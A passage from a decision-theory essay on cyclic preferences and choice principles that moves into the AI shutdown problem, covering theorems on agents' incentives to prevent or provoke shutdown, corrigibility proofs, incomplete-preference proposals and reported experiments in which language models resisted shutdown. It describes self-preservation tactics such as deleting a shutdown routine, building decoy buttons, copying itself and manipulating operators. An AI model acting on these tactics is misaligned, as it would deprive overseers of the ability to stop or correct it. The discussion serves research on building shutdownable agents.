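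If this theory rules out X in a smaller decision, the agent must prefer some other option, Y, to X, and that preference must count towards the ranking. If the larger decision doesn't introduce a cycle involving X and Y, the preference still counts there, and the theory still rules out X. In the three-box case, every pairwise preference belongs to the cycle, and Gallow holds that the player should be indifferent between all three boxes.

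Orthodox causal theory, which ranks options by their expected value given what the agent currently thinks it will do, still violates the restated IIA. Gallow shows this with a case called Fortunate Prediction. A predictor that is right 80 per cent of the time has filled three boxes: F, an exact duplicate of F, and G. If it expected the player to take F or the duplicate, those two hold $50 each and G is empty. If it expected the player to take G, G holds $60 and the other two are empty.

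| Menu | Chance that the predictor expected F or its duplicate | Value of F | Value of G |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| F, duplicate, G | 60% | $30 | $24 |
| F, G | 50% | $25 | $30 |

These figures assume that the player initially thinks she is equally likely to take each available box. Orthodox theory permits F when the duplicate is on the menu but requires G when it isn't. She is indifferent between the duplicate and F and prefers G to both, so the duplicate doesn't form a cycle. The restated IIA therefore applies, and orthodox theory violates it. Gallow's theory selects G from both menus. If the player chose G, she would expect it to be worth $38 more than F, but if she chose F, she would expect it to be worth only $28 more than G.

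Gallow's theory is stable, meaning that its recommendations don't depend on how likely the agent thinks it is to choose each option. Gallow's later paper, *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability*, proves that no stable theory can satisfy the sure-thing principle, which Cubitt and Sugden needed for their result on money pumps, if it also meets two modest conditions. The theory must reject an option whose best outcome is clearly worse than the worst outcome of every other option, and, for an agent with no particular attitude to risk, it must treat an expected sum like the same sum for certain. Orthodox causal theory satisfies the sure-thing principle, so a causal theorist who switches to Gallow's theory to keep the restated IIA has to give up the sure-thing principle, another principle of consistent choice.

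### Possible selves as voters

The three boxes are closely related to Condorcet's voting example. Briggs (2010), in *Decision-Theoretic Paradoxes as Voting Paradoxes*, treats decision rules as voting rules in which the agent's possible future selves vote on what to do. In the three-box case, each voter is the player as she would be after taking a particular box, with the beliefs she would then have about the predictor:

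| Box she has taken | Best ($70) | Middle ($0) | Worst (−$70) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | B | A | C |
| B | C | B | A |
| C | A | C | B |

Two of the three voters prefer B to A, two prefer A to C, and two prefer C to B. C matters to the comparison between A and B because taking C off the menu also removes the only voter who prefers A to B.

In *Tournament Decision Theory*, Podgorski (2022) restates Briggs's result that no way of ranking the options can satisfy both of two conditions. The first is that A must rank above B if no possible self values A less than B and at least one values A more. The second is that the ranking of A and B must depend only on how the self who takes A and the self who takes B value the options.

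Podgorski proves a related theorem about a version of IIA in which the ranking of A and B may depend only on the values those options have for the self who takes A and the self who takes B. Suppose A and C have the same value, both for the self who takes A and for the self who takes C. They must then tie, so they must compare with B in the same way. But the self who takes B may value A and C differently, and the selves who take A and C may disagree about B. None of those values can affect the comparison with B, which leaves only the value each option has for the self who takes it. Evidential theory ranks options by that value, so a causal theorist who takes M rather than L has to reject this version of IIA.

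Podgorski responds by no longer assigning each option an overall value. Instead, tournament decision theory compares the options two at a time. To compare X with Y, we work out how much more X is worth than Y to the self who takes X, do the same for the self who takes Y, and add the two figures. X wins if the total is positive. The theory then applies a rule, such as the top cycle, to choose the overall winners from these results. In the three-box case, B beats A by $70 for the self who takes A and by $70 for the self who takes B. C beats B and A beats C by the same margins, so all three boxes are in the top cycle and the player may take any of them.

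The theory permits some violations of the original IIA. In an example from Caspar Hare and Brian Hedden, a perfectly reliable demon fills three crates:

| Expected choice | In A | In B | In C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1,000 | 1,001 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

B is never worse than A and is sometimes better, so an agent choosing from {A, B} must take B. But C beats B and A beats C, so when C is also available, the agent may take A. Podgorski accepts that this violates IIA but considers the violation fairly mild. If the top cycle determines the winners, adding an option changes which of the others are permissible only if the added option is itself permissible. A ridiculous extra option therefore can't change the agent's choice, as it can in some rival theories.

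Under No New Cycles, the same behaviour isn't a violation, because C forms a cycle with A and B. Gallow notes that tournament theories like Podgorski's always satisfy the restated principles. An agent could therefore follow Podgorski's theory under either account of a subdecision, and it would take the same crate in both cases.

### Does No New Cycles exempt too much?

The restated IIA still has content, although No New Cycles invites the charge that it protects IIA by exempting the cases that threaten it. Of the 24 choice functions for three options, the original IIA rules out 18. Assuming that the pairwise preferences are rational, the restated IIA still rules out the 12 of these without a cycle, including the restaurant customer's. It also counts against orthodox causal theory in Fortunate Prediction. But it exempts the six with a cycle, so it can no longer help us decide whether cyclic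 preferences are rational.

Mr. S. can't simply claim this exemption. No New Cycles concerns preferences that it would be rational to have, and the player can justify each of hers by calculating what the boxes are worth. If Mr. S.'s preferences are irrational, as the money-pump argument is meant to show, his three posts don't form a cycle of the relevant kind. He would first have to show that his preferences are rational, which is the question in dispute.

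The condition also seems broader than it needs to be. Sophie, the student choosing a major, has a cycle among physics, philosophy and political science, but prefers mathematics to all three. If those preferences are rational, she may not choose physics when the only other option is mathematics. Adding philosophy and political science creates a cycle that includes physics, so the restated IIA no longer forbids choosing it, even though mathematics is still her favorite. Gallow's argument that the theory obeys the restated IIA only requires that no new cycle include both the rejected option and the one that beats it. A condition limited to such cycles would let the restated IIA rule out physics for Sophie and still exempt the three boxes.

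One can deny that verdicts on pairs carry over to larger menus without mentioning cycles. One way to do so arises from a case of the philosopher Andy Egan's, in which pressing a button would kill all psychopaths. The agent would like that unless she is a psychopath herself, but she thinks that only a psychopath would press it. Most people's intuition is that she shouldn't press it. In *Push the Button* (2012), Ahmed argues that this intuition leads to an untenable violation of transitivity in another case.

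Schwarz's *CDT for reflective agents* discusses a version of the argument from a later book by Ahmed. In it, Egan's button is A, and a second button, B, has the same effect for a small fee but isn't evidence that the person pressing it is a psychopath. The agent prefers B to doing nothing, and A to B because A saves her the fee. But if the intuition about Egan's case is right, she prefers doing nothing to A.

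Schwarz replies that the value of pressing A depends on the menu. If the options are A and B, causal theory recommends A, so the agent should expect to press it and conclude that she is probably a psychopath. In Schwarz's example, pressing A is then worth −90. If the options are A and doing nothing, she should end up 90 per cent inclined to do nothing, and pressing A is then worth 0. Her verdict on the first menu therefore doesn't carry over to the second. This explanation isn't tailored to cycles, but it relies on the agent's probabilities for her own choices, which Gallow excludes from the test for a subdecision.

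The philosopher Jordan Howard Sobel drew a related distinction before Gallow. In *Cyclical Preferences and World Bayesianism*, he argues that rational pairwise preferences, understood as hypothetical choices, can form a cycle, but that rational preferences in the ordinary sense, which compare how much the agent actually values things, cannot.

### A tragedy of the commons within one agent

Under No New Cycles, the player still pays the assistant and still loses $60 on average. Gallow accepts this and compares her to a community that ruins a shared resource even though each member acts rationally. At each step she is like a separate person making a separate decision, and she can't bind the person who will choose next.

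Other writers have defended a similar view of sequences. In *Money Pump with Foresight*, Rabinowicz suggests that rationality applies to each action and not to the series as a whole, and questions whether being exploitable proves an agent irrational. In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, Schwarz argues that an agent controls only its present choice and should treat its future choices like those of another agent.

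The same problem arises without a cycle. In Ahmed's Newcomb insurance case, an agent first takes one or two boxes and then bets on whether a predictor foresaw that choice. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) finds that an agent who applies causal decision theory at each step, while looking ahead, always bets that the predictor was right. Whichever number of boxes it takes, it would have made $50 more by taking the other number and betting that the predictor was wrong. The paper also objects that the agent's beliefs before it deliberates determine how many boxes it takes, though deliberation should be able to change those beliefs.

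Gustafsson's reply to Hedden's comparison with the Prisoner's Dilemma seems to apply here too. Herders who overgraze a pasture each want grass for their own animals, but the player wants the same money at both steps, so it is hard to see why she can't cooperate with her earlier self by refusing to switch. A causal theorist can answer that the boxes are already full when she gets the chance to switch, and that switching is worth $10 more on average. That answer depends on judging the second choice separately from the first, as decision-tree separability requires.

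Gallow leaves open whether a rational agent should keep to its plans. Causal and evidential theorists can each hold that it should, and causal theorists who do would avoid the $60 loss. In *Exploiting Cyclic Preference*, Ahmed (2017) tries to prevent exploitation by changing how an agent chooses in a sequence. His approach includes the rule of self-regulation.

Causal theorists who accept the loss can also no longer use one argument against evidential theory. The philosopher Ian Wells argues against evidential theory with a sequence of choices in which its followers predictably end up poorer than followers of causal theory. Here, whatever the predictor expected, the player who pays $60 to have B offered first ends up $60 poorer than an evidential theorist who doesn't pay, refuses A and then takes B. Gallow therefore concludes that anyone who accepts Wells's argument must also give up Minimal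 CDT.

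## Does a requirement to accept shutdown create a preference cycle?

The player with the three boxes has cyclic preferences because of what she believes about the predictor. An artificial agent could acquire them from the way its designers write a shutdown requirement. Suppose they want an agent that produces as much as it can but stops when its operator asks. It should prefer shutting down to carrying on if the operator has asked it to stop, and the reverse otherwise. No fixed ranking of the two options can give both preferences.

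The designers could define each outcome to include whether the operator requested shutdown. The agent would then prefer shutting down to carrying on if there was a request, and carrying on to shutting down if there was not. But the designers also want the agent to let the operator decide whether to make a request, so it must have no preference between carrying on without a request and shutting down after one. Suppose it is indifferent between these two when carrying on would produce ten units of output. If carrying on would produce eleven, the agent will presumably prefer that, which gives it a reason to stop the operator from making a request. If carrying on would produce only nine, the agent has a reason to provoke a request.

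### Three theorems about the shutdown button

Soares and colleagues, who posed the shutdown problem in 2015, showed that agents that maximise expected utility often have an incentive to cause or prevent the pressing of a shutdown button. Thornley proves more general theorems and states conditions under which agents will act on that incentive.

In the first theorem, the agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to get someone to press it. Say it puts the chance of a press at 50 per cent if it leaves the button alone, 10 per cent if it tries to prevent a press, and 90 per cent if it tries to cause one. Its choice affects nothing else. The theorem assumes six conditions:

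- Menu-independence: the other options on the menu don't affect its preferences.
- Transitivity: this rules out cycles like the coffee drinker's.
- Backward induction: it looks at least one step ahead.
- Better chances: it prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of getting X rather than Y.
- Indifference to shifted chances: if it is indifferent between two prospects, it doesn't mind moving probability from one to the other.
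- Indifference to manipulation: it is indifferent between two histories that differ only in whether it tried to interfere with the button.

Under these conditions, an agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will reliably try to prevent a press, and an agent that prefers a press will reliably try to cause one. With the figures above, trying gives the first agent a 90 per cent chance of carrying on, against 50 per cent if it leaves the button alone. A run that follows an attempt to block the button is technically a different history from the same run without the attempt, but indifference to manipulation lets the agent treat the two as equally good.

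An agent could escape this result by having no preference about the button. The second theorem shows why that is difficult. It assumes that the agent's preferences are menu-independent, transitive and complete. Completeness rules out preferential gaps, so an agent that lacks a preference between X and Y must be indifferent between them. It then prefers anything it likes more than X to Y as well, and anything it likes less than X it also likes less than Y.

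Thornley illustrates this with an agent that discovers facts. Its run may be short or long, it can find between zero and five facts in either, and it prefers more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. The agent can be indifferent between each short run and at most one long run, because it ranks all the long runs differently, so it is indifferent in at most six pairs. In the other 30 or more, it prefers one run to the other, and so often has a reason to interfere with the button.

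A third theorem, which holds under similar conditions, concerns how much an agent would give up to interfere with shutdown. Suppose the fact-finder would rather discover 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first, and doesn't care whether it shuts down at once or after a step in which it finds nothing. It will give up the 50 facts if that prevents a shutdown before the second step. More patient agents will give up more, but an agent with no patience would be of little use.

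Giving an agent cyclic preferences, which the theorems don't cover, isn't enough to stop it from interfering with the shutdown button. Thornley thinks useful agents could perhaps violate transitivity, but finds it hard to see, from transitivity's role in the first proof, how violating it would stop them from interfering.

### Preferences before and after a request

Thorstad restated the first theorem in June 2026 and questioned whether it tells us what an agent will do once someone has asked it to shut down. (The restatement gives better chances in terms of weak preference. That would allow an agent to be indifferent between the three actions, so the theorem needs the original, strict version.)

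Thorstad compares the agent to a dog that picks up something disgusting on a walk and drops it on command. The dog's unconditional preference is to eat it, but conditional on hearing the command, he prefers to drop it. The theorem describes an agent's unconditional preferences. To capture conditional preferences, Thorstad adds an earlier stage at which a human may ask the agent to shut down, and argues that a request can change the agent's choice in two ways.

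A shutdown request is evidence that carrying on could end badly, so an agent that wanted to carry on may want to shut down once it receives the request, even if it still satisfies all six conditions. The request also becomes part of the history, and an agent that cares about human wishes won't be indifferent between complying with the request and trying to frustrate it. Such an agent violates indifference to manipulation.

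The effect on beliefs depends on how much the agent thinks it has to learn. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) analyses a game in which a robot can act at once, do nothing or defer to a human. If the robot is certain what the human wants and knows that the human sometimes makes mistakes, deferring is never its best move, because the human will sometimes choose the worse option and the robot could always choose the better one itself.

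The effect on histories depends on whether designers can make an agent averse to obstructing shutdown requests. Thornley doubts that training could give us much assurance that they had succeeded. Designers might train an agent not to block access to the button, but it could still hide behaviour that people would dislike, make threats, build a decoy button or create copies of itself that don't respond to the real one. If they trained against each of these, the agent might learn a list of specific aversions rather than a general one. Even an agent with a general aversion might obstruct a request if it found an unusually good opportunity to pursue its goals.

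Thorstad replies that designers need to train in this particular aversion only if the agent is otherwise willing to cause a catastrophe and resist requests to stop, and that the theorem doesn't show this. That is a fair objection to using the theorem as evidence of existential risk, which is Thorstad's main concern. But the added stage covers only what the agent does after the human has had a chance to ask, so an agent that obeys requests to stop may still learn to avoid receiving them.

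Experiments from 2025 suggest that whether language models resist shutdown depends on their instructions. Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. Thorstad reports that the three most capable models resisted between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. When the user's prompt also told them to comply with shutdown, the figure fell to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's figure fell to 2 per cent only when the instruction gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction". Benavoli and colleagues note that most models resisted more when the instruction was in the system prompt, which developers normally use for instructions that take precedence.

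### A rule that depends on the menu

The dog's preference reverses when he hears the command, but a cycle needs a third option. Here is a case constructed for illustration. An operator has asked an agent to shut down, and the request stays in force throughout. The agent's possible options are:

- S: shut down, with no output.
- H: carry on with a large run that ignores the request, with an output of 10.
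- L: finish a smaller run that the operator has allowed, with an output of 4.

Suppose the designers tell the agent to honour the request whenever shutdown is on the menu, and otherwise to produce as much as it can. From {S, H}, it chooses S, because the rule forbids H. From {H, L}, it chooses H for the higher output, since the rule doesn't apply when shutdown isn't available. From {S, L}, it chooses L, because the operator has allowed the smaller run and shutting down would achieve nothing. Its pairwise preferences are therefore S ≻ H, H ≻ L and L ≻ S, which form a cycle.

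Unlike the coffee drinker, this agent knows what to do when it has all three options. The rule applies, so the agent excludes H and chooses L over S on output. Its ranking within any one menu has no cycle, and one appears only when we combine its choices from different pairs. But the agent violates menu-independence, because it ranks L above H when shutdown is available and H above L when it isn't.

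The rule is also easy to get around if the agent can first delete its own shutdown routine. If it keeps the routine, it faces all three options and chooses L, but if it deletes the routine, it faces only H and L and chooses H. An agent that looks ahead prefers H to L, so it deletes the routine unless something else in its instructions forbids that.

Now suppose the designers write a different rule. The agent must rank every permitted option above every forbidden one, whatever the menu, and use output only to choose between options of the same kind. S and L are permitted and H is forbidden, so it ranks L first, then S, then H. The two rules disagree about only one menu:

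| Menu | Rule applies only if shutdown is available | Permitted always ranks above forbidden |
| --- | --- | --- |
| {S, H} | S | S |
| {H, L} | H | L |
| {S, L} | L | L |
| {S, H, L} | L | L |

Under the second rule, one ranking accounts for every choice, so there is no cycle and no violation of the independence of irrelevant alternatives. The agent gains nothing by deleting its shutdown routine, because it would choose L either way. Both rules require the agent to honour the request when it can shut down, so the cycle under the first rule comes from making the requirement depend on the menu, not from the requirement itself.

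The operator's reason for wanting to stop the large run is just as good when the shutdown routine is missing, and the agent can still choose L, which the operator has allowed. So it isn't a reasonable excuse for the first rule to say that nobody can disobey a request they are unable to carry out. That excuse treats H as a different outcome when shutdown is unavailable, just as staying at home was a different outcome for Maurice when he couldn't go mountaineering. It would be reasonable if H were the agent's only option.

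### Making the instruction part of the outcome

Benavoli and colleagues examine the simpler reversal, in which an agent should prefer shutting down after one instruction and carrying on after another. In their model, each act combines a status, running or shut down, with a way of doing the task. They want the agent never to block a shutdown that the human has ordered or cause one that the human hasn't. They also assume that its preferences about status are independent of its preferences about the task. If the agent ranks all the acts consistently, the value of each act is the value of its status plus the value of its way of doing the task.

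Suppose tasks are worth between 0 and 10. For the robot to obey every order to shut down, being shut down must be worth over 10 more than running, or a good enough task could tempt it to continue. For it to obey every order to keep running, running must be worth over 10 more than being shut down. No fixed pair of values can satisfy both. The robot can meet both demands only if the value of its status depends on the instruction, for example with a bonus of 20 for whichever status the human ordered:

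| Instruction | Value of running | Value of being shut down |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keep running | task + 20 | task |
| Shut down | task | task + 20 |

Including the instruction in the description of each outcome therefore removes the reversal. The robot always prefers "shut down, as ordered" to "running, against orders", and "running, as ordered" to "shut down, against orders". The new description also seems to pass Gustafsson's test for when two outcomes differ, since it isn't irrational to care whether one is following an instruction.

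A bonus of 20 fails if the robot has three tasks worth up to 10 each, since finishing them all could be worth 30. The bonus has to grow with the number of tasks. An infinite bonus would be large enough, but adding it to a good task and to a bad one gives the same total, so the robot couldn't tell them apart. Benavoli and colleagues therefore propose a lexicographic ranking. The robot compares acts first by whether they comply with the instruction and considers the task only to break ties, so no amount of work can outweigh compliance. The second rule for S, H and L has the same form.

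A lexicographic ranking can lead to strange choices when outcomes are uncertain. Benavoli and colleagues give the example of a robot that ranks "do not kill" above everything else and refuses to drive to fetch a coffee, because driving always carries some risk of killing someone. They expect less trouble with shutdown, since the instruction is clear and people can prepare for its effects. But a robot that could never be certain of complying might still give up all its output to make compliance slightly more likely.

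The robot might also fail to learn such a ranking from examples. If the examples don't record which instruction the human gave, some will show a preference for shutting down and others for carrying on, with nothing to explain the difference. The robot will learn whichever preference is more common and apply it after both instructions. Benavoli and colleagues think it is more sensible to build in the instruction's priority and use examples only to learn about the tasks.

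### Corrections in any direction

An operator may want to redirect an agent rather than stop it. Turner (2021), in *Corrigibility Can Be VNM-Incoherent*, argues that accepting every such correction can conflict with the expected-utility axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern (VNM). An agent that satisfies these axioms acts as if each outcome had a fixed utility and chooses the option with the highest utility on average.

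In a simplified version of Turner's example, an agent starts in the middle of three rooms, and its reward depends on which room it is in after ten steps. At the first step, the operator will send the agent to a room of the operator's choice unless the agent disables the correction mechanism. If the agent disables it, the agent can go to any room.

Suppose the operator would send the agent to the right-hand room. The agent strictly prefers to accept this only if that room is worth more than every room it could reach by itself. But it could reach that room by itself, so it can't strictly prefer to accept. It can be willing to accept only if no other room is worth more. To be willing to accept a correction towards any of the three rooms, it must value them all equally, and then it has no goal of its own to pursue.

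The designers could instead make every room worth more if the agent reaches it through a correction. The agent would then accept any correction the operator had planned, but it would also manipulate the operator into making unplanned corrections when it could. To accept planned corrections without seeking others, it would have to rank the same final states differently in different situations.

This conflicts with a fixed ranking, but it isn't yet a cycle. A commenter on Turner's post describes a case that comes closer. An agent in a hallway should walk right when a switch is set to R and left when it is set to L. If the operator keeps changing the switch, the agent passes the same spot repeatedly. An agent that moved only to positions it valued more could never return to one it had left, so the hallway agent's preferences seem cyclic if we consider only its position. If we also include the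 switch setting, the agent just prefers to walk in the direction the switch indicates.

Another commenter objects that the proof fails if an outcome is the agent's whole history rather than its final state. The commenter argues that an operator who cares about corrigibility cares how the agent got to a room, so the outcome should include this. Turner accepts that a utility function over histories could rule out disabling the correction mechanism, but calls this a "hacky prohibition" rather than a deep solution. In a note from May 2023, Turner stands by the post's narrow technical claims but considers them irrelevant in practice, because the post treats a reward function as the agent's goal. In real training, rewards are usually used to adjust a neural network, which may not end up pursuing them.

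### A preference about the request itself

An agent without cyclic preferences may still interfere with the shutdown request. Suppose the agent with the second rule can act before the operator decides whether to ask it to shut down. If no request comes, the large run is permitted and produces 10, but if one comes, the best the agent can do is the smaller run, which produces 4. Both outcomes comply with the rule, so the agent prefers the one with more output. Under the conditions of the first theorem, it will try to prevent the request.

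The lexicographic robot has the same incentive if a shutdown reduces its output, but this can't affect its behaviour in the model, because the human gives the instruction before the robot acts. The designers could also forbid interference with requests and rank that prohibition lexicographically above output, so that no amount of output could outweigh it. They would still have to specify everything that counts as interference.

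Another approach is to compensate the agent for the output it loses. Thornley discusses Stuart Armstrong's 2015 proposal to add a correcting term to the agent's utility so that it is always indifferent to whether the button is pressed. In the example above, a request would have to bring a bonus of 6, or 16 if the large run could produce 20. The term has to change with the situation, and Thornley notes that such an agent would violate menu-independence.

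A commenter suggests similar compensation for the agent in the three rooms, so that it gains nothing by causing or avoiding a correction. Turner replies that manipulating the operator would still be one of its best options, since an indifferent agent has no reason to avoid it. Soares and colleagues had already found several ways in which agents with Armstrong's correcting term fail to be shutdownable. Thornley therefore explores giving up completeness instead, so that an agent can lack a preference about when it shuts down without being indifferent.

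## Do agents with no preference about when they are shut down avoid cycles?

Thornley proposes training agents to satisfy a condition called Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), to keep them from interfering with their own shutdown. A trajectory is a complete history of an agent's run, and its length is the time until shutdown. An agent that satisfies POST has preferences between many trajectories of the same length but none between trajectories of different lengths. For example, a fact-finding agent would prefer finding five facts to finding three in runs of the same length, but would have no preference between a long run with five facts and a short run with three.

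Thornley defines preference by what an agent reliably chooses from a pair, so the agent lacks a preference between two options if it would sometimes choose one and sometimes the other. From a larger menu, the agent rejects any option if it prefers another on the menu, and it picks at random from the rest. For example, if the menu has short runs with three and four facts and long runs with two and five, the agent takes either the short run with four or the long run with five.

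These preferences can't form a cycle unless the agent's preferences over trajectories of a single length do. The agent strictly prefers one trajectory to another only if they have the same length, so a chain of strict preferences can't include trajectories of different lengths. If the agent's preferences within each length are acyclic, every finite menu of trajectories has at least one option to which the agent prefers no other. The agent also satisfies the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), because if it prefers one trajectory to another on a small menu, it still does when more options are added.

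An agent that was indifferent between runs of different lengths, rather than having a preferential gap between them, could be led into a run it liked less. Suppose it preferred four facts to three in a short run but was indifferent between either of these and a long run with five. A trader could offer it a tiny reward to swap the short run with four facts for the long run, and another to swap the long run for the short run with three. Because the agent was indifferent, each reward would be enough to make it accept. If the agent has a preferential gap instead, a tiny reward doesn't make it prefer the swap, so it need not accept.

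### Gaps and money pumps

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) studies a condition called strong acyclicity, which forbids any circle of weak preferences (≽) that contains a strict one. This excludes the trader's circle as well as ordinary cycles. An agent can meet the condition with preferences that are neither complete nor transitive. For example, it may prefer A to B and B to C but have a gap between A and C. Preferences are strongly acyclic exactly when it is possible to fill in all their gaps and get a complete, transitive ranking.

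Petersen proves that when outcomes are certain, no sequence of offers can force an agent with strongly acyclic preferences into a sure loss, even if it never looks ahead. But some sequences still allow a loss. Suppose the agent holds A, which it prefers to A−, but has no preference between A and B or between B and A−. If someone offers to swap A for B and then B for A−, the agent may accept both and end up with A− when it could have kept A.

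To prevent this, Petersen proposes a rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality. From the plans that are acceptable when it chooses, the agent picks one that none of the others beat earlier. Once it has swapped A for B, it can keep B or take A−. The plan that leads to A− was worse than the plan of keeping A, so the agent keeps B. Petersen proves that the rule also works when chance events occur along the way, but if the agent reconsiders its plan at every step, the proof also assumes that the probability of an event does not depend on what the agent plans to do after it.

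The agent has no preference between B and A−, so its plan only breaks a tie here. Mr. S., by contrast, could keep his $25 only by turning down a post he strictly preferred.

### Will the agent fill in its gaps?

Wentworth and Lorell (2023) argue in *Why Not Subagents?* that an agent with incomplete preferences can do better by committing itself to more complete ones. In their example, an agent has a gap between mushroom and anchovy pizza and won't swap either for the other. Suppose it has mushroom but prefers pepperoni, and someone will offer it anchovy for the mushroom and then pepperoni for the anchovy. It refuses the first offer and keeps the mushroom pizza. If it had committed itself to accepting that offer at least some of the time, it would have had a chance of getting pepperoni.

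Thornley replied in a forum discussion that the loss comes from the way the agent trades. An agent that foresees both offers can plan to accept them, so it gains nothing by forming a preference where it has none. An agent that doesn't foresee the second offer doesn't know what it is missing, so it has no reason to change its preferences. Thornley accepts that a designer or a training process with more foresight could still give the agent the extra preference.

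Filling the gap doesn't always help, though. Suppose an agent without foresight first picks mushroom or anchovy in one of two equally likely situations. In the first, it will be offered pepperoni only if it picked anchovy. In the second, it will be offered a better anchovy pizza only if it picked mushroom. If it picks mushroom with probability p, it ends up with a worse pizza than one it could have had with probability 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p). This is one-half whatever p is, so a fixed preference between the first two pizzas makes no difference. If the first situation has a 60 per cent chance, always picking anchovy lowers the risk to 40 per cent, but the agent needs foresight to lower it further.

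A related worry is that an agent might fill the gaps in its preferences merely by making choices. Once it has passed up A for B, Petersen's rule stops it from taking A−, as if it had acquired a preference. Petersen argues that this confuses what the agent does with what it was permitted to do. A hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare hay with water may set off towards the hay. We can then predict where it will end up, but it could equally well have gone to the water. Petersen also considers agents that discover options they had never thought of. Without chance events, the number of mutually incomparable options permanently limits how complete such an agent's preferences can become.

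Thornley concedes that an agent with gaps in its preferences may have no reason to preserve them. If it came to prefer mushroom to anchovy, it would start choosing mushroom every time, and its present preferences give it no reason to object to that. It might therefore let someone remove the gaps that keep it from resisting shutdown. Designers could try to train it to value its current pattern of preferences, but Thornley wouldn't want to rely on this.

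### A cycle among lotteries

The dispute is harder to settle when the agent doesn't know which offers it will get. Suppose that if it takes the anchovy, there is an even chance that someone will then offer it pepperoni. Taking the anchovy gives it a lottery between anchovy and pepperoni, so it will get either something it prefers to mushroom or something it can't compare with mushroom. A commenter argued that it should therefore prefer the lottery to keeping mushroom.

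This argument relies on a dominance principle that treats gaps as harmless. Under the principle, an agent must prefer X to Y if two things are true:

- In every state of the world, it either likes X's outcome at least as much as Y's or has a gap between them.
- In some state, it strictly prefers X's outcome.

Thornley showed that this principle produces a cycle. Let A+ and B+ be slightly better versions of A and B, and let B− be a slightly worse version of B. The agent has a gap between every version of A and every version of B. One coin toss determines the outcome of each lottery:

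| Prospect | Heads | Tails | Why it beats the next row |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B | B | B | B beats B− on heads, with a gap on tails |
| B− or A+ | B− | A+ | A+ beats A on tails, with a gap on heads |
| A | A | A | A beats A− on heads, with a gap on tails |
| A− or B+ | A− | B+ | B+ beats B on tails, with a gap on heads |
| B | B | B | |

The principle therefore requires B ≻ (B− or A+) ≻ A ≻ (A− or B+) ≻ B.

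Every step of the cycle holds in the table, which uses the same toss throughout. So the commenter was wrong to reply that the cycle depends on matching up the states differently for each comparison, and the principle itself has to change.

Thornley accepts a weaker principle, which requires the agent to prefer X to Y when it likes X's outcome at least as much as Y's in every state and strictly prefers it in some state. The principle doesn't apply if there is a gap in any state. It also can't produce a cycle if the agent's preferences over outcomes are strongly acyclic, because a cycle would require a circle of weak preferences with a strict step in at least one state. The agent can refuse the uncertain trade for anchovy without violating the weaker principle.

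### Lotteries that share only some lengths

The same problem arises for a POST-agent if A is a short run and B is a long one. Two of the four prospects in the table can then have either length, while the other two can have only one. Thornley calls two lotteries same-length if they have exactly the same possible lengths, and part-shared-length if their possible lengths only partly overlap. The two lotteries compared at each step of the four-step cycle are part-shared-length.

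Thornley uses a longer cycle to argue that a POST-agent should have no preferences between such lotteries. An agent wants to make money for its user, and there are three equally likely states. Each cell gives the money it makes and the length of the run:

| Prospect | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | $3, short | $3, short | $3, short |
| B | $2, short | $2, short | $5, long |
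| C | $1, short | $4, long | $4, long |
| D | $3, long | $3, long | $3, long |
| E | $5, short | $2, long | $2, long |
| F | $4, short | $4, short | $1, long |

In two of the three states, each prospect gives a trajectory that is preferred to the next prospect's. In the remaining state, their trajectories differ in length. F compares with A in the same way. This longer cycle also counts against a more cautious principle that requires the better prospect to give the preferred trajectory in two-thirds of the states, whereas in the four-step cycle it does so in only half. Adding more states and trajectories produces cycles that count against even more cautious versions of the principle.

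Thornley concludes that the agent has no preference between any two part-shared-length lotteries. The argument assumes that the agent's preferences over lotteries are acyclic. It also assumes that if the agent had any preference between part-shared-length lotteries, it would have one in the clearest cases, where it prefers one lottery's outcome in nearly every state and never prefers the other's. Preferences in those cases would form a cycle, which the first assumption rules out. Because the argument assumes acyclicity, POST alone doesn't rule out cycles among lotteries. Thornley expects competent agents to avoid them and thinks we can probably train agents to do so.

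A smaller example, which is not Thornley's, shows why POST alone is not enough. An agent prefers more output to less in runs of the same length, and each of these lotteries gives it an even chance of two lengths:

| Lottery | Output in a run of length 1 | Length 2 | Length 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X | 0 | 1 | not possible |
| Y | not possible | 0 | 1 |
| Z | 1 | not possible | 0 |

Suppose the agent compares two lotteries only by their trajectories of the length they share. It prefers X to Y based on their trajectories of length 2, Y to Z based on those of length 3, and Z to X based on those of length 1. Its preferences over lotteries are cyclic, yet it satisfies POST because it has no preference between any two trajectories of different lengths. Its preferences also satisfy another of Thornley's conditions, that an agent prefers one lottery to another only if it prefers some possible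 trajectory of the first to some possible trajectory of the second.

Thornley's conclusion rules out this way of comparing lotteries. All three pairs are part-shared-length, so the agent should have no preference within any pair and choose at random. But this conclusion again depends on assuming acyclicity. Finding out whether a trained agent had such a cycle would require testing its choices between lotteries as well as between trajectories.

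### How the agent compares lotteries outside training

Thornley argues that a competent agent would never face part-shared-length lotteries, because it would never consider any length impossible. If it did, no later evidence could change that judgement, and it would accept a ruinous bet against that length. Even a choice between allowing and resisting shutdown is then a choice between same-length lotteries. One option might give a 99 per cent chance of early shutdown and the other 1 per cent, but both lengths are possible under each option.

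To work out what the agent does in such cases, Thornley adds a condition called Neutrality. Under Neutrality, if two lotteries have the same possible lengths, and the agent likes the first at least as much given each length and more given some length, it always chooses the first. Thornley's example is a free ice cream whose flavour depends on the spin of a wheel. A customer with no preference between the flavours won't pay the seller a dollar to bias the wheel. Likewise, an agent with no preference between different lengths shouldn't give anything up to make one more likely.

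In Thornley's example, an agent that cares only about paperclips can give up one paperclip to make early shutdown less likely:

| Action | Total if shut down early | Total if shut down late | Expected total | Sum of the two totals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
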